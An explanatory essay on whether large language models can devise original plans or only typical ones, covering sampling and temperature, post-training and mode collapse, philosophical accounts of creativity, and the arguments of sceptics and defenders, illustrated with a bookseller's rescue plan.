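# Can large language models produce original plans, or only the most typical ones?

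## How language models write, and what would count as an original plan

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are assistants of this kind, and people now ask them for plans as readily as for facts. They ask how to save a failing shop, which experiment to run, or how to win a local election. The models learn from text that people have already written, and the versions in public use often give similar answers to the same open-ended question. Researchers disagree about whether this similarity reflects a limit on what the models can devise or a tendency that later training introduced and other methods can undo. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing something about how a model arrives at an answer and defining "original" strictly enough to test.

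### From probabilities to an answer

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The program then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and computes again. An answer of five hundred tokens takes five hundred draws. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train these models, writes the probability of a whole text as a product, in which each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it:

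P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Products of this kind shrink very fast. If every token in a five-hundred-token answer had a probability of 0.9, the whole answer would have a probability of about one in 10²³. The model would almost never repeat that answer word for word, even if it was an ordinary one. The same idea can still recur from one run to the next, because its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the wordings that express it.

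A setting called temperature changes how likely the model is to choose each option. Suppose a bookseller asks for a plan to rescue her shop, and the model has three candidates for the first step: discounts at 0.6, evening events at 0.3, and lending books for a monthly fee at 0.1. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1 nothing changes. At 0.5 the probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Because the ranking stays the same, a high temperature makes the lending idea more likely, but never the most likely. It also makes misspellings and non sequiturs more likely.

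As the temperature approaches zero, the program takes the most likely token at each step, a method called greedy decoding. This gives essentially the same answer every time, but that answer is not necessarily the model's most typical one. For example, one opening might have a probability of 0.6 and lead to ten equally likely continuations, while another has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a single continuation nine times in ten. Greedy decoding takes the first opening and produces an answer with a probability of 0.06, although the most likely answer from the second opening has a probability of 0.36.

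Users can no longer set the temperature on many current models. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.5 Flash* advises against setting it on Gemini 3 models, on the grounds that the model manages its own sampling. According to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page, that model ignores any custom value, and Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to delete the setting from their code. OpenAI had restricted the setting earlier. In the forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a developer posted an error message from a model that accepts only the default temperature of 1. Studying the effect of temperature therefore requires models that still let users change it.

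Recent models also tend to produce reasoning before the visible answer. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that users cannot switch this reasoning off on one of the company's models. The visible plan then depends on the reasoning the model happened to draw first, so two runs can start from different reasoning and end in different plans. Within a single run, the model can also write out the obvious plan, find fault with it and drop it before the visible answer begins.

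### How training sets the probabilities

The probabilities come from training, which begins with text prediction. Training on a very large body of text adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the tokens that really came next receive higher probabilities. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for 0.01. Training lowers the average penalty. The result is a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush and the governor of Florida, then moved through executive orders and plant breeders' rights to the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, gave only Bush's name and the dates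 of his two terms.

Post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant, accounts for the difference. It starts with imitation, in which the developer applies the same prediction penalty to questions paired with good answers, and the model learns the format.

Training on preferences comes next. Raters compare two answers to the same question, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. The assistant then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the features of high-scoring answers more likely. Imitation works token by token, whereas the score here applies to the whole response. Developers also subtract a penalty for straying from the model as it stood when this stage began, which they call the reference model. In symbols, training maximises

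average reward − β × D(trained model ‖ reference model)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. A large β keeps the two close, and a small one gives the optimiser more freedom to chase reward.

In the last stage, the reward depends on whether an answer is correct. A mathematics problem has a known result, and code either passes its tests or fails them, so no rater has to judge which answer is better. The model tries problems, and training makes its successful attempts more likely.

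Real recipes have departed from this textbook order. According to Lambert's summary, OpenAI's 2022 recipe for InstructGPT used about 10,000 example answers, comparisons on roughly 100,000 questions and a similar number of questions for reinforcement learning, with no stage that trained for correctness. Tülu 3, in 2024, used about a million examples, a million preference pairs and a small final run on some 10,000 checkable problems. DeepSeek trained R1 with a long run of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems near the start, then returned to imitation with about 800,000 filtered samples, and used preferences only at the end. In 2026, several developers train separate specialist models and then teach a single model to reproduce all of them. Kimi K3 was trained from nine such specialists.

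In a base model, a high probability is an estimate that similar text usually continues in this way. In an aligned model, meaning one that has been through post-training, a high probability also reflects what earned reward. The aligned model's most probable plan may be the most common one in the training text, one that raters liked, or one that repeatedly passed tests. Researchers call a high-probability answer, or family of answers, a mode. Mode collapse occurs when a model's answers concentrate on one or a few modes although many other good answers exist.

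### Probability, diversity and novelty

The complaint that language models only produce typical plans can refer to any of three properties, probability, diversity or novelty, and none of them determines the others. Probability is how likely the model is to give a particular answer to a particular question. Diversity is how much the answers in a set differ from one another. Novelty is how much an answer differs from what existed before it, in the training text or in the world.

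A string of fifty tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 is extremely improbable under almost any model, and nothing like it has ever appeared in print, but it is useless. Improbability is therefore no evidence of a good idea, and pushing a model towards improbable text will mostly produce rubbish.

Suppose a model gives the bookseller a brilliant plan that no one has thought of, and repeats it every time she asks. The plan is new, even though the model's answers have no diversity and the plan's probability is close to one. That is enough for her, since she needs only one plan. But if ten thousand other booksellers ask the same question and get the same plan, it may stop working once competing shops have all adopted it.

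The opposite case is at least as common in ordinary life. A model returns twenty plans, including a loyalty card, a café corner, a children's reading hour and a better website. The plans differ a good deal from one another, but all are clichés. This set would score high on a measure of diversity, so a high score doesn't show that the plans are original.

Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that variation across outputs is good or bad only relative to a task. Differing answers are useful when a user asks for story ideas, but they are errors when the question is what the capital of France is. Dhingra also separates variety across repeated answers from variety within a single answer, and reports that current models lean towards the second. A model asked for a plan can therefore look inventive to a reader by listing ten strategies, even if it lists the same ten for everyone.

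### What makes an idea original

Novelty alone is easy to produce, as the random string shows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), the standard definition of creativity in psychology is novelty plus value, and many trace it to Kant's remark that "there can be original nonsense". Likewise, a plan is original if it is new and also works or is worth having. The philosopher Margaret Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, adds surprise as a third condition, but surprise varies with the audience and is the hardest of the three to test.

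Boden calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. She imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl has done something imaginative, even though Shakespeare made the comparison first. Boden's 1998 paper, *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, explicitly extends psychological creativity to ideas that are new to an AI system.

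The test is hard to apply to a language model. The girl gets credit because she had not read the play, but a model's training text covers a large share of what people have published, almost certainly including *Macbeth*, so the same line from a model is probably recall. For a model, "new to its maker" has to mean something like "absent from the training text, in any wording". An idea that is new to a model in this sense is more likely to be new to everyone than an idea that is new to one person. It may still not be, because people have done and thought a great deal that they never wrote down.

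Livingston's *Explicating ‘creativity’* uses examples from the high jump, which suit planning better than examples from poetry do. Valeriy Brumel set six world records in the 1960s with the familiar straddle technique. Richard Fosbury won Olympic gold in 1968 with a new backward jump that was named after him, and Debbie Brill independently developed a similar one about two years after he did. Livingston considers Brumel superb but not creative, and Fosbury and Brill creative, because in his account creativity is independently devising a new and effective means to an end. By that standard, a model that comes up with a scheme one shop tried in 1994 and never wrote about is creative, like Brill, but a model that only executes the standard rescue plan better than any consultant is not.

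Following Livingston, "value" here should mean only that the means are effective for their intended end. This is his reply to philosophers who object that a new method of torture can be creative although nothing about it is good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alison Hills and Alexander Bird go further and would call even a device that fails at its purpose creative, provided that it is new and came about in the right way. They may be right about what the word means, but their definition is little help to someone who has to choose a plan and live with the result.

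Boden also distinguishes three ways of reaching a new idea. Combining puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. Exploring means finding a new idea that an existing style of thought already permitted. Transforming changes the style of thought itself, so that ideas it had excluded become possible, as when mathematicians reached non-Euclidean geometry by dropping one of Euclid's axioms. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classifies move 37 by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, as exploring, because the move was unforeseen but within the rules of the game, and relativity theory as transforming.

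*Universe of Thoughts* (2025) adapts the scheme to problem solving. A solver can combine by drawing on a new source of structure, explore by trying a new candidate under the same rules, or transform by changing the rules about which solutions are allowed. For the bookseller, borrowing the subscription model from a gym is combining, finding a neglected kind of customer for an ordinary bookshop is exploring, and dropping the assumption that a bookshop sells books is at least a small transformation.

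Some researchers have used the scheme to argue that models' creativity is limited. *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) argued that models might manage combining and exploring at most, because they rely on the distributions they learned from, and that the training methods of the time could not produce transformation. This premise fits text prediction much better than training on rewards for correct answers, where the model learns from its own attempts. A later survey, *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), sorts methods by the kind of creativity each might yield and accepts that methods that challenge established assumptions could approach transformation.

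### Why a plan is harder than a metaphor

A plan is a set of linked actions that someone chooses to reach a goal under constraints such as money, time, law and the likely reactions of other people. The links make originality difficult. Boden points out that even when ideas are simply combined, the audience must be able to find some intelligible path between them. A metaphor needs only one good path. Comparing sleep to knitting, for example, works because both mend.

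The steps of a plan have to fit together, and an unusual step tends to break the usual ones around it. Suppose the bookseller starts lending books for a monthly fee. Her income now arrives in small regular sums, so the big Christmas order that a normal bookshop depends on no longer makes sense. She can't return unsold copies to the publisher after a dozen members have read them. A loyalty discount, which is part of every standard rescue plan, now rewards customers for buying books, which she would rather they did less. If a model adds one unusual step to an otherwise typical plan, it makes the plan worse.

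If each of six unusual steps had an 80 per cent chance of fitting with the others, and the chances were independent, all six would fit about a quarter of the time. Raising the temperature does not improve those odds, since it makes unusual steps more frequent without making them compatible. In principle, a model can still write unusual steps that fit together, because the probability of each later token depends on the steps already written. Once the plan includes the lending scheme, a good model should give more probability to steps that suit it. Experiments have to test whether models do this well over a long plan.

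Because a plan's steps are linked, nobody can judge its novelty one step at a time. The sequence may be new even if every action in it is familiar, just as a new recipe can use only common ingredients.

Someone also has to find out whether the plan is any good. Writing about programs that evolve images by altering their own rules, Boden remarked that the transformations were the easy part. It was hard to state the values clearly enough for the program to select the best results, so a person usually had to choose. Where people could state the criteria, as in locating leaks in oil pipelines, the program could apply them itself. A checker is a procedure that reliably determines whether a proposed solution works. Mathematicians can use proof checkers and programmers can run tests, but the bookseller can only use her judgement beforehand and look at her accounts a year later.

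## The rival answers and the arguments for them

Researchers have four explanations for why a model might offer the bookseller a loyalty card and a children's reading hour. Some hold that a system trained on past text cannot get far beyond what is typical of that text. Others think the model has a wider range that post-training hides. A third group argues that original plans come from proposing many candidates and testing them, so a model should not be judged by a single answer. A few researchers doubt that the answers are as alike as critics say, or think that only the wording has converged, rather than the ideas. A person can consistently hold more than one of these positions.

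### Beliefs that run ahead of the evidence

In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", now the best-known sceptical phrase about them. They argued that a model strings words together according to how words have combined in its training text. It has no intention to communicate and no picture of the world or of its reader, so any meaning comes from the person who reads the output. They were mainly warning about the harms of ever larger models, including their energy use and the prejudices in text from the web. Their argument about understanding doesn't settle whether a model can produce an original plan, because a program that recombined phrases without understanding them could still, very occasionally, produce a plan that is new and works.

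In *Theory Is All You Need*, the strategy scholars Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that a large language model's ability to restate text cannot produce new knowledge. They think the parrot label underrates the models, which they credit with a superhuman capacity to memorise and restate text. But they argue that a model learns which words go together from text people have already written, and that when it states a truth, it does so because that truth was frequent in the text. New knowledge, in their account, often starts from a belief that the available evidence does not support, a mismatch they call data-belief asymmetry. Someone who holds such a belief works out a causal theory of what would make it come true and uses it to decide what to try, and the trial produces new evidence. They argue that a model cannot hold a belief that goes against most of its text and has no causal theory to direct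 an experiment, so it can produce nothing new except "random flukes" of sampling.

They illustrate this with an imaginary language model trained on everything people had written by 1633, the year of Galileo's trial. Ptolemy, Aristotle and centuries of textbooks put the earth at the centre of the universe, and only a small share of the text would support Copernicus. The model's answers would therefore describe Galileo as deluded, but would be more favourable to the astrology of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, because it was popular even though it was wrong.

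Their longest example is powered flight. Before the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903, the evidence against it looked strong. The scientist Joseph LeConte had pointed out in 1888 that no bird heavier than fifty pounds can fly. Otto Lilienthal died in a flying accident in 1896, and Samuel Langley's machine failed before a large audience nine weeks before the Wrights' success. Wilbur Wright wrote that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". The brothers studied much the same evidence as the sceptics but looked for different things in it. LeConte had compared the weights of birds, while they watched how birds position their wings in a turn. They studied Lilienthal's records to find out why he had failed, and learned from their own experiments that some of his figures for lift were too high. They divided flight into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering, and tested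 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, where mistakes did little harm.

Felin and Holweg partly acknowledge a weakness in using the Wright brothers as evidence about human minds. The example relies on a contrarian belief that turned out to be right, and nobody can reliably tell such beliefs from delusions in advance. Human experts doubted flight too, including LeConte and Lord Kelvin, who said he had not "the slightest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation. A model that failed to anticipate the Wrights would have made the same mistake as most experts of the time. The Galileo example has a different problem, because it asks the model for a verdict, while a planner needs candidate ideas. If asked for the best case that the earth moves, the model would draw on different texts in the same training data, including Copernicus.

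Felin has since described a real counterpart of the 1633 model in *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a set of short essays that grew out of a conference debate. Researchers in Zurich trained a family of models called Ranke-4B on books and newspapers from before cut-off dates between 1913 and 1946. According to Felin, the models reproduce the dominant beliefs of their period and do not theorise about the future. But the models are small, and he reports no trial comparing them with well-informed people of the period on the same problem.

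Two other contributors to the debate reply to the argument itself. Felipe Csaszar answers that humans, too, learn only from past experience. Karim Lakhani points out that the Wrights built on thirty years of aviation research, and says that most innovation recombines existing knowledge. Felin answers that recombination explains too little. There are astronomically many possible combinations and nearly all are useless, so something has to make a few of them stand out, and in people a theory does that. Models already rank the combinations by probability, so this answer is less decisive than it would be if they combined things at random. Felin says they rank them by what has gone together in the past, and whether he is right depends on what a model's probabilities actually measure.

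### Breakthroughs at the far end of a scale

In *Mean Articulation Machines*, McBride (2026) argues that training gives the greatest weight to patterns that occur often. When a model computes probabilities for the next token, a few tokens get nearly all of the probability, and the rest form a long tail of values close to zero. Sampling methods can then cut off the tail. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps the likeliest tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total, say 0.9, and discards the others. Suppose the bookseller's three possible first steps were single tokens. Discounts at 0.6 and evening events at 0.3 already add up to 0.9, so the lending scheme at 0.1 is discarded, and the model will never choose it, however many times it is run. An idea that contradicts a settled consensus is at an even greater disadvantage, because hardly any text exists to steer the model away from the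 consensus.

*Mean Articulation Machines* ranks a strategist's tasks by how hard they are for a large language model. The easiest are summaries, document templates and the standard frameworks for analysing a firm. Analogies and familiar combinations come next, along with what McBride calls simple strategy ideation, such as suggesting a loyalty programme to a maker of home fitness equipment. Causal reasoning and strategies that break with an industry's logic are harder still, in "the red zone". The hardest are long-range planning and ideas that contradict several accepted facts at once. McBride treats such ideas as an extreme case of what Boden calls transformation.

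This position allows more than the paper's title suggests. McBride considers models good at analogies, and the bookseller's gym-style lending scheme is one, so it would count as original if it were new and worked. But he rules out models producing a plan like Apple's for the first iPhone, which went against five assumptions the industry held in 2007: that a phone needed physical keys or a stylus, a removable battery, a cut-down operating system, a plastic screen and, in an expensive model, a 3G connection.

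But Apple had ordinary engineering reasons for some of these choices. A sealed battery allowed a thinner and sturdier phone, and the 3G chips of the time used too much power and took up too much space. A designer who weighed those constraints could have reached the unusual choice without believing anything the evidence contradicted. Unusual conclusions can follow from common knowledge when someone combines enough of it, and the iPhone is at least partly an example.

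McBride also cites test results in which models from 2025 trail people by roughly 20 to 30 per cent on several kinds of reasoning. Newer models have since replaced those, and a gap that changes from year to year cannot prove that the architecture itself is limited. McBride acknowledges that no benchmark measures whether a person or a machine can produce truly novel ideas. His view that breakthroughs are out of reach for models therefore depends on an inference from how they work.

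### The argument from improbability

Stripped of its examples, the inference runs like this:

- The probability that a model gives an answer follows how common such text was in the past.
- An original plan is improbable given past text.
- Models produce only probable answers.
- Therefore models do not produce original plans.

Each premise is true in some sense of "probable", but it is hard to find a single sense in which all of them are true.

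A model's probabilities are conditional on the prompt, so a plan that is improbable in general may be likely given a particular prompt. Suppose the bookseller's shop is above a physiotherapy clinic, her lease forbids food, and half her customers are retired teachers. Perhaps one bookseller in 200,000 would give such a description. If a model gives a certain plan a probability of 0.2 after that description and zero after any other, the plan's probability across all booksellers is one in a million. The plan is rare because her situation is rare, so the model can produce it without favouring improbable responses.

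McBride defines the centre of gravity relative to a prompt, so he can reply that the model gives a typical answer to an unusual question, and that the credit belongs to whoever made the question unusual. Mari Sako argues similarly, in the debate that Chatterji and colleagues published, that strategy begins with framing the problem, and that people do the framing. This is a fair description of some cases, but the bookseller only reported facts about her lease and her customers, and the model worked out a plan from them. Models that reason before answering also write some of the text that their answers are conditioned on. The sceptic can answer that this reasoning will be typical too. It may be, but that would have to be shown by studying how models behave, because the premises do not imply it.

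Another problem with the premise about past text is that a model has to generalise rather than rely on a table of frequencies. Such a table would be useless for any question containing a sentence that nobody had written before, as most long questions do. Generalising can make something new the most likely answer. For example, the product of two nine-digit numbers that no one has ever multiplied appears nowhere in the training text, yet a model that has learned to multiply will give the correct digits the highest probability. Although the product isn't creative, it shows that an answer can be both new and probable.

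The sceptics accept part of this but dispute how far it goes. McBride credits models with recognising that differently worded sentences express the same idea, and Felin and Holweg grant that models can produce new sentences and generalise to some extent by analogy. But McBride cites experiments from 2023 in which models could decode a text whose letters had been shifted thirteen places along the alphabet, a common puzzle, but failed when the shift was two or eight. Someone who had grasped the rule would find all three shifts equally easy. Those models had learned something between a rule and a habit, and tests are again needed to show how close later models have come to the rule.

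The premise is also out of date for an aligned model, since reward has changed the probabilities. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who took part in the same debate, replies that the usual methods keep a model close to the distribution it learned in pretraining, because moving far from it makes the model unstable. One such restraint is the penalty in the training objective, β × D. Suppose an idea has a probability of one in a million in the reference model and training makes it almost certain. If nothing else changes, D rises to the natural logarithm of a million, about 13.8. With β at 0.02, the penalty is about 0.28, which discourages the change but can be outweighed by a large enough reward. Finding the idea is harder, because training can only reward answers that the model has produced, and it seldom produces a one-in-a-million answer.

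The remaining premise, that models produce only probable answers, is false if taken literally, since sampling produces improbable answers at the rate their probabilities imply. If a good unusual plan has a probability of one in 10,000, then 10,000 independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing it at least once, and 30,000 attempts have a 95 per cent chance. McBride's point about truncation limits this reply, because a discarded token never appears. But truncation removes individual tokens, and a plan can be unusual without containing an unusual token. For example, a plan might involve six decisions, each with the bookseller's original odds. If top-p sampling removes the third option every time, the remaining two have probabilities of two-thirds and one-third. The plan that always takes the likelier option then comes up only about 9 per cent of the time, and the one that always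 takes the less likely option comes up about once in 729 attempts, even though truncation removes none of its steps.

Felin and Holweg already allow for such cases, which they call flukes. The word is fair as long as nobody can tell the good plan from the thousands of others generated with it. An unusual plan may also be so improbable, say one in a billion, that 10,000 attempts will almost certainly miss it. The argument therefore gives a good reason to expect that a single answer will rarely contain an original plan, but it does not show that models cannot produce one.

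### A range that post-training hides

A base model and the assistant that developers make from it usually have the same architecture. If the architecture alone caused the sameness, both should show it equally. West and Potts (2025) reported a difference in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, and other researchers have built an explanation on findings like theirs.

The most developed version of this argument comes from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like what is familiar and trust what is easy to read, so the raters who compare answers during preference training should favour the more conventional of two equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues call this tendency typicality bias and say they can detect it in preference data. The reward model learns the bias, which does little harm when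 a question has one right answer. But a request for a joke has thousands of acceptable answers, and training pushes the model towards the one that was already the most conventional. Since the cause lies in the data, better reward models and better optimisation would not remove it.

They also maintain that the model can still produce less typical answers, even though it doesn't by default. When asked for one joke, it gives the most typical one, but when asked for several jokes with their probabilities, it gives a range closer to what the base model learned. In their creative-writing tests, this change of wording recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity.

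People who work with these models had noticed the narrowing earlier but had trouble finding the cause. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, described it in OpenAI's text-davinci-002. The original title blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training on raters' preferences, but OpenAI turned out not to have trained this model with RLHF. A correction told readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever the post said RLHF, and a follow-up, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, explained that the actual method had used the same human feedback data in another way. A later forum post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, suggested that the cause might be training the model to imitate highly rated samples, as OpenAI had done. It reported more collapse in that model than in models trained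 with RLHF, some of which were less predictable than base models. The web essay *Generative AI mode collapse* nevertheless describes a severe loss of creativity as a side effect of preference training in general.

Typicality bias could still have played a part in this episode, since raters had chosen the samples that the model imitated. The episode also shows how easily people settle on a cause without knowing how a company trained its model. Several stages of post-training could narrow a model's answers, each in a different way.

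Even if this explanation were entirely correct, Felin, Holweg and McBride could reply that post-training hides the range of the base model, which the base model learned from past text. McBride says that a model contains the full distribution of its training data but favours the common parts. Recovering the less common parts might give the bookseller twenty schemes that various shops have tried, instead of the five that everyone recommends. She would be better off, but only a new combination of those schemes could be original.

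### Many candidates and a test

Csaszar expects language models to serve as components in larger systems, as transistors do in circuits. He thinks critics caricature the procedure as a chief executive asking a model what to do and receiving an answer. In a larger system, one copy of a model might propose a plan, another attack it, a third play the competitors and a fourth the customers, and the system would repeat the cycle many times. Programs for chess and Go show why this could work. They combine a fairly rough judgement of each position with a search through a huge number of moves, and the search makes up for the roughness. On this account, originality should be judged by the plans that survive the selection, and a typical first answer is weak evidence of what the whole system can produce.

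The strength of this defence depends on how accurate the test is. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is excellent, and a reviewer approves 90 per cent of excellent plans and 1 per cent of the others. From 10,000 plans, the reviewer will approve about 100 ordinary ones and, on average, 0.9 excellent ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of the plans approved for the bookseller will be excellent, even though this reviewer is more accurate than any real consultant. A proof checker makes practically no such errors, which is why searching for proofs is much more promising than searching for strategies. Csaszar concedes the point. He writes that strategy has remained largely unverifiable, and that AI will learn it only if researchers build benchmarks for it, for instance by having models forecast how share prices react to companies' announcements.

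Felin's contribution to the debate also suggests that a reviewer that has learned from past successes may reintroduce the typical answer at the end of the process. He cites a study in which venture capitalists who adopted predictive software moved towards companies that resembled earlier winners and missed some of the rare great successes. Another study he cites found that disagreement among judges was the best predictor of a start-up's success. If that holds more widely, a system that averages the opinions of many simulated judges will discard the plans it should keep. James Evans, a sociologist in the same debate, would rather let users see the disagreement than have a system pick one polished recommendation.

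Csaszar, Lee and colleagues (2026) introduced the journal issue that contains the debate with an essay also called *Can AI Do Strategy?*. They describe two ways of thinking about progress and call the choice between them an open empirical question. In the first, AI takes on more of strategy as it gets better at causal reasoning, until it can build entirely new models of how a business could work. In the second, only measured performance matters, and people could come to trust a system that relies on search or prediction, even if it doesn't reason as they do. Most of the other papers in INFORMS's *Special Issue on Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026) test particular tasks, including predictions about acquisitions, analogies and business simulations.

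### Similar compared with what?

All of these explanations assume that models' answers are markedly similar. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) question the evidence for this from a 2025 study. That study found that models repeat themselves and one another, a result named the Artificial Hivemind. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that two answers to the same question share a subject and usually a format, so they will score as similar even if their ideas differ. The 2025 study compared them with answers to unrelated questions, which makes almost anything look uniform. A fair comparison would use answers to the same question that express different ideas, or answers from people. Schaeffer and colleagues add that less common ideas already appear alongside the dominant one, so a different prompt could bring them out. They accept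 that answers concentrate on a favourite, and they find some excess similarity even against their stricter comparison, but they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, argues that more uniform writing is not by itself evidence of more uniform thought, because two people can express one idea in different words or use nearly the same words to make opposite points. In a study of programming contests, he found that the code grew more alike while the approaches stayed varied. He attributes this to what programmers delegate: they choose the method themselves and leave the variable names to the assistant.

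That explanation is less reassuring for planning than for programming. Burtch notes that users who leave the approach to the model should expect approaches to converge too. A bookseller who asks for a plan to save her shop has left nearly every important choice to the model. Burtch's evidence also concerns finished work by people who had help, and they may have rejected many typical suggestions.

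### The facts in dispute

The disagreement is partly about the meaning of words such as "novel", but experiments can settle much of it. Felin, Holweg and McBride's argument depends on text prediction itself favouring the typical answer, while Zhang and colleagues' argument depends on it preserving a wide range of answers. Researchers can test which is right by studying base models, which have had no post-training. If these models do produce a wide range, researchers can then test which stage of post-training narrows it, and whether raters' preference for familiar answers is the cause.

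Measuring how similar the answers are requires a fair comparison that counts ideas instead of phrases. If prompting, sampling or further training then restores the variety without making the answers worse, the sameness is only a default tendency. The sceptics' explanation becomes more plausible if every remedy produces only clichés or nonsense.

Models' answers can become varied again without becoming original, so the claim that models can find solutions absent from their training text needs separate evidence. Felin and Holweg expect flukes at most, while Csaszar expects search to find such solutions wherever a good test exists. A single well-documented discovery would refute the claim that this is impossible, but it would not show that discoveries come easily, or that they happen at all where no test exists. Strategy is the hardest case for every position because it has no such test. It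 is still unclear what strategies models propose when asked, and whether anyone can recognise a good, unusual one before trying it.

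## Whether learning to predict text leads to the most typical answer

The objective of text prediction doesn't favour the typical answer, although Felin, Holweg and McBride's argument depends on its doing so. A model that met this objective perfectly would produce every kind of continuation as often as people do, including the rare ones. Real models fall short of this in ways that sometimes favour clichés, and the usual methods of sampling text from a model can narrow its range much more. The evidence is mixed on whether a model can combine several unusual choices in one plan.

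### What the objective rewards

Cross-entropy is the average logarithmic penalty per token in text prediction. Suppose that in every hundred texts advising a shop like the bookseller's, 60 start with discounts, 30 with evening events and 10 with lending books. A model that gives these openings probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has an average penalty of about 0.90. If it instead gives discounts 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each, its penalty is slightly lower on the 60 discount texts but rises to 4.6 on each of the others, which brings the average to about 1.85. If it gave lending a probability of zero, a single lending text would make the penalty infinite.

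No model can do better than match the frequencies, because

cross-entropy = H(text) + D(text ‖ model)

where H, the entropy, measures how varied the texts are, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the texts' frequencies and the model's probabilities. Training can't change H, and D is zero only when the probabilities equal the frequencies. An objective that counted correct first guesses would work differently. The best policy would then be to predict discounts every time and be right 60 per cent of the time, and a model could drop the lending scheme at no cost. The intuition that a predictor must produce the average answer fits that objective much better than the one developers use.

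A search through many candidates can only find answers the model sometimes produces, so it matters that the model keeps some probability on rare ones. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *The Coverage Principle*. They measure how often an answer drawn from the training distribution is at least N times less probable under the model than in the data. If this seldom happens, the model has good coverage, and picking the best of roughly N attempts will work nearly as well as the data allow. They prove that text prediction improves coverage, and that coverage can improve faster than cross-entropy as the training data grow.

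The theorem guarantees coverage only of what the data contain, which helps the sceptics. The objective keeps the lending scheme available even if only one consultant in ten thousand recommends it. But whether the model can produce a scheme that no text supports depends on how it generalises, and Chen and colleagues see little hope for a task whose good answers the data don't cover at all.

### How real models miss the ideal

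Psychologists can measure how much people vary in continuing a sentence by showing many people an unfinished one, asking for the next word, and recording the share who give each word. Ilia (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, found that GPT-2, BLOOM and ChatGPT reproduced this variation rather poorly. *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (2024) compared three older model families with people and found that most gave far too little probability to the words people supplied, often by several orders of magnitude.

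This doesn't show that the models were too conventional, because a model that gives people's words too little probability must give other words too much, and those could be either odd or common. Larger models matched people's answers better in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026), which used Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same text.

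Another kind of error does favour the most typical answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) proves a small result about a learner that can't tell certain situations apart. For example, suppose there are ten equally common kinds of bookshop, each with its own best remedy. In the training text, consultants recommend the right remedy 70 per cent of the time and a loyalty card the other 30 per cent. A model that can tell the shops apart gives the right remedy a probability of 0.7 and the loyalty card 0.3. A model that can't tell them apart minimises cross-entropy by giving the loyalty card 0.3 and each of the ten remedies 0.07. The loyalty card becomes its most likely answer for every shop, although it was the minority answer for each of them in the training text.

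Pipis and colleagues used the result to explain why reasoning models get stuck repeating themselves. Restating a known fact is easy in any proof, while the useful next step differs between proofs. They tested models on problems from a school mathematics contest. At a temperature of zero, OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, looped in about 30 per cent of its answers, compared with 4 per cent for the larger model. Raising the temperature largely removed the loops, but the small model's answers remained much longer than the larger model's because it still gave too little probability to the steps that made progress.

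They didn't study business plans, but the mechanism would apply. A model would produce clichés because it didn't understand the particular case, and a better model or a fuller description of the shop could fix that. McBride's explanation differs because it places the centre of gravity in the training text.

### Why the likeliest text is unusual

A program that always looks for the most likely sequence can produce dull text even if its probabilities are perfect. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The most likely result of a hundred flips is a hundred heads, with a probability of about 6.5 in 10²³. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less likely, but there are more than 10²⁸ such sequences, and together they occur about 8 per cent of the time. The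 number of heads is between 50 and 70 in about 97 per cent of trials. The most likely sequence therefore practically never occurs, and it has none of the tails that real runs contain.

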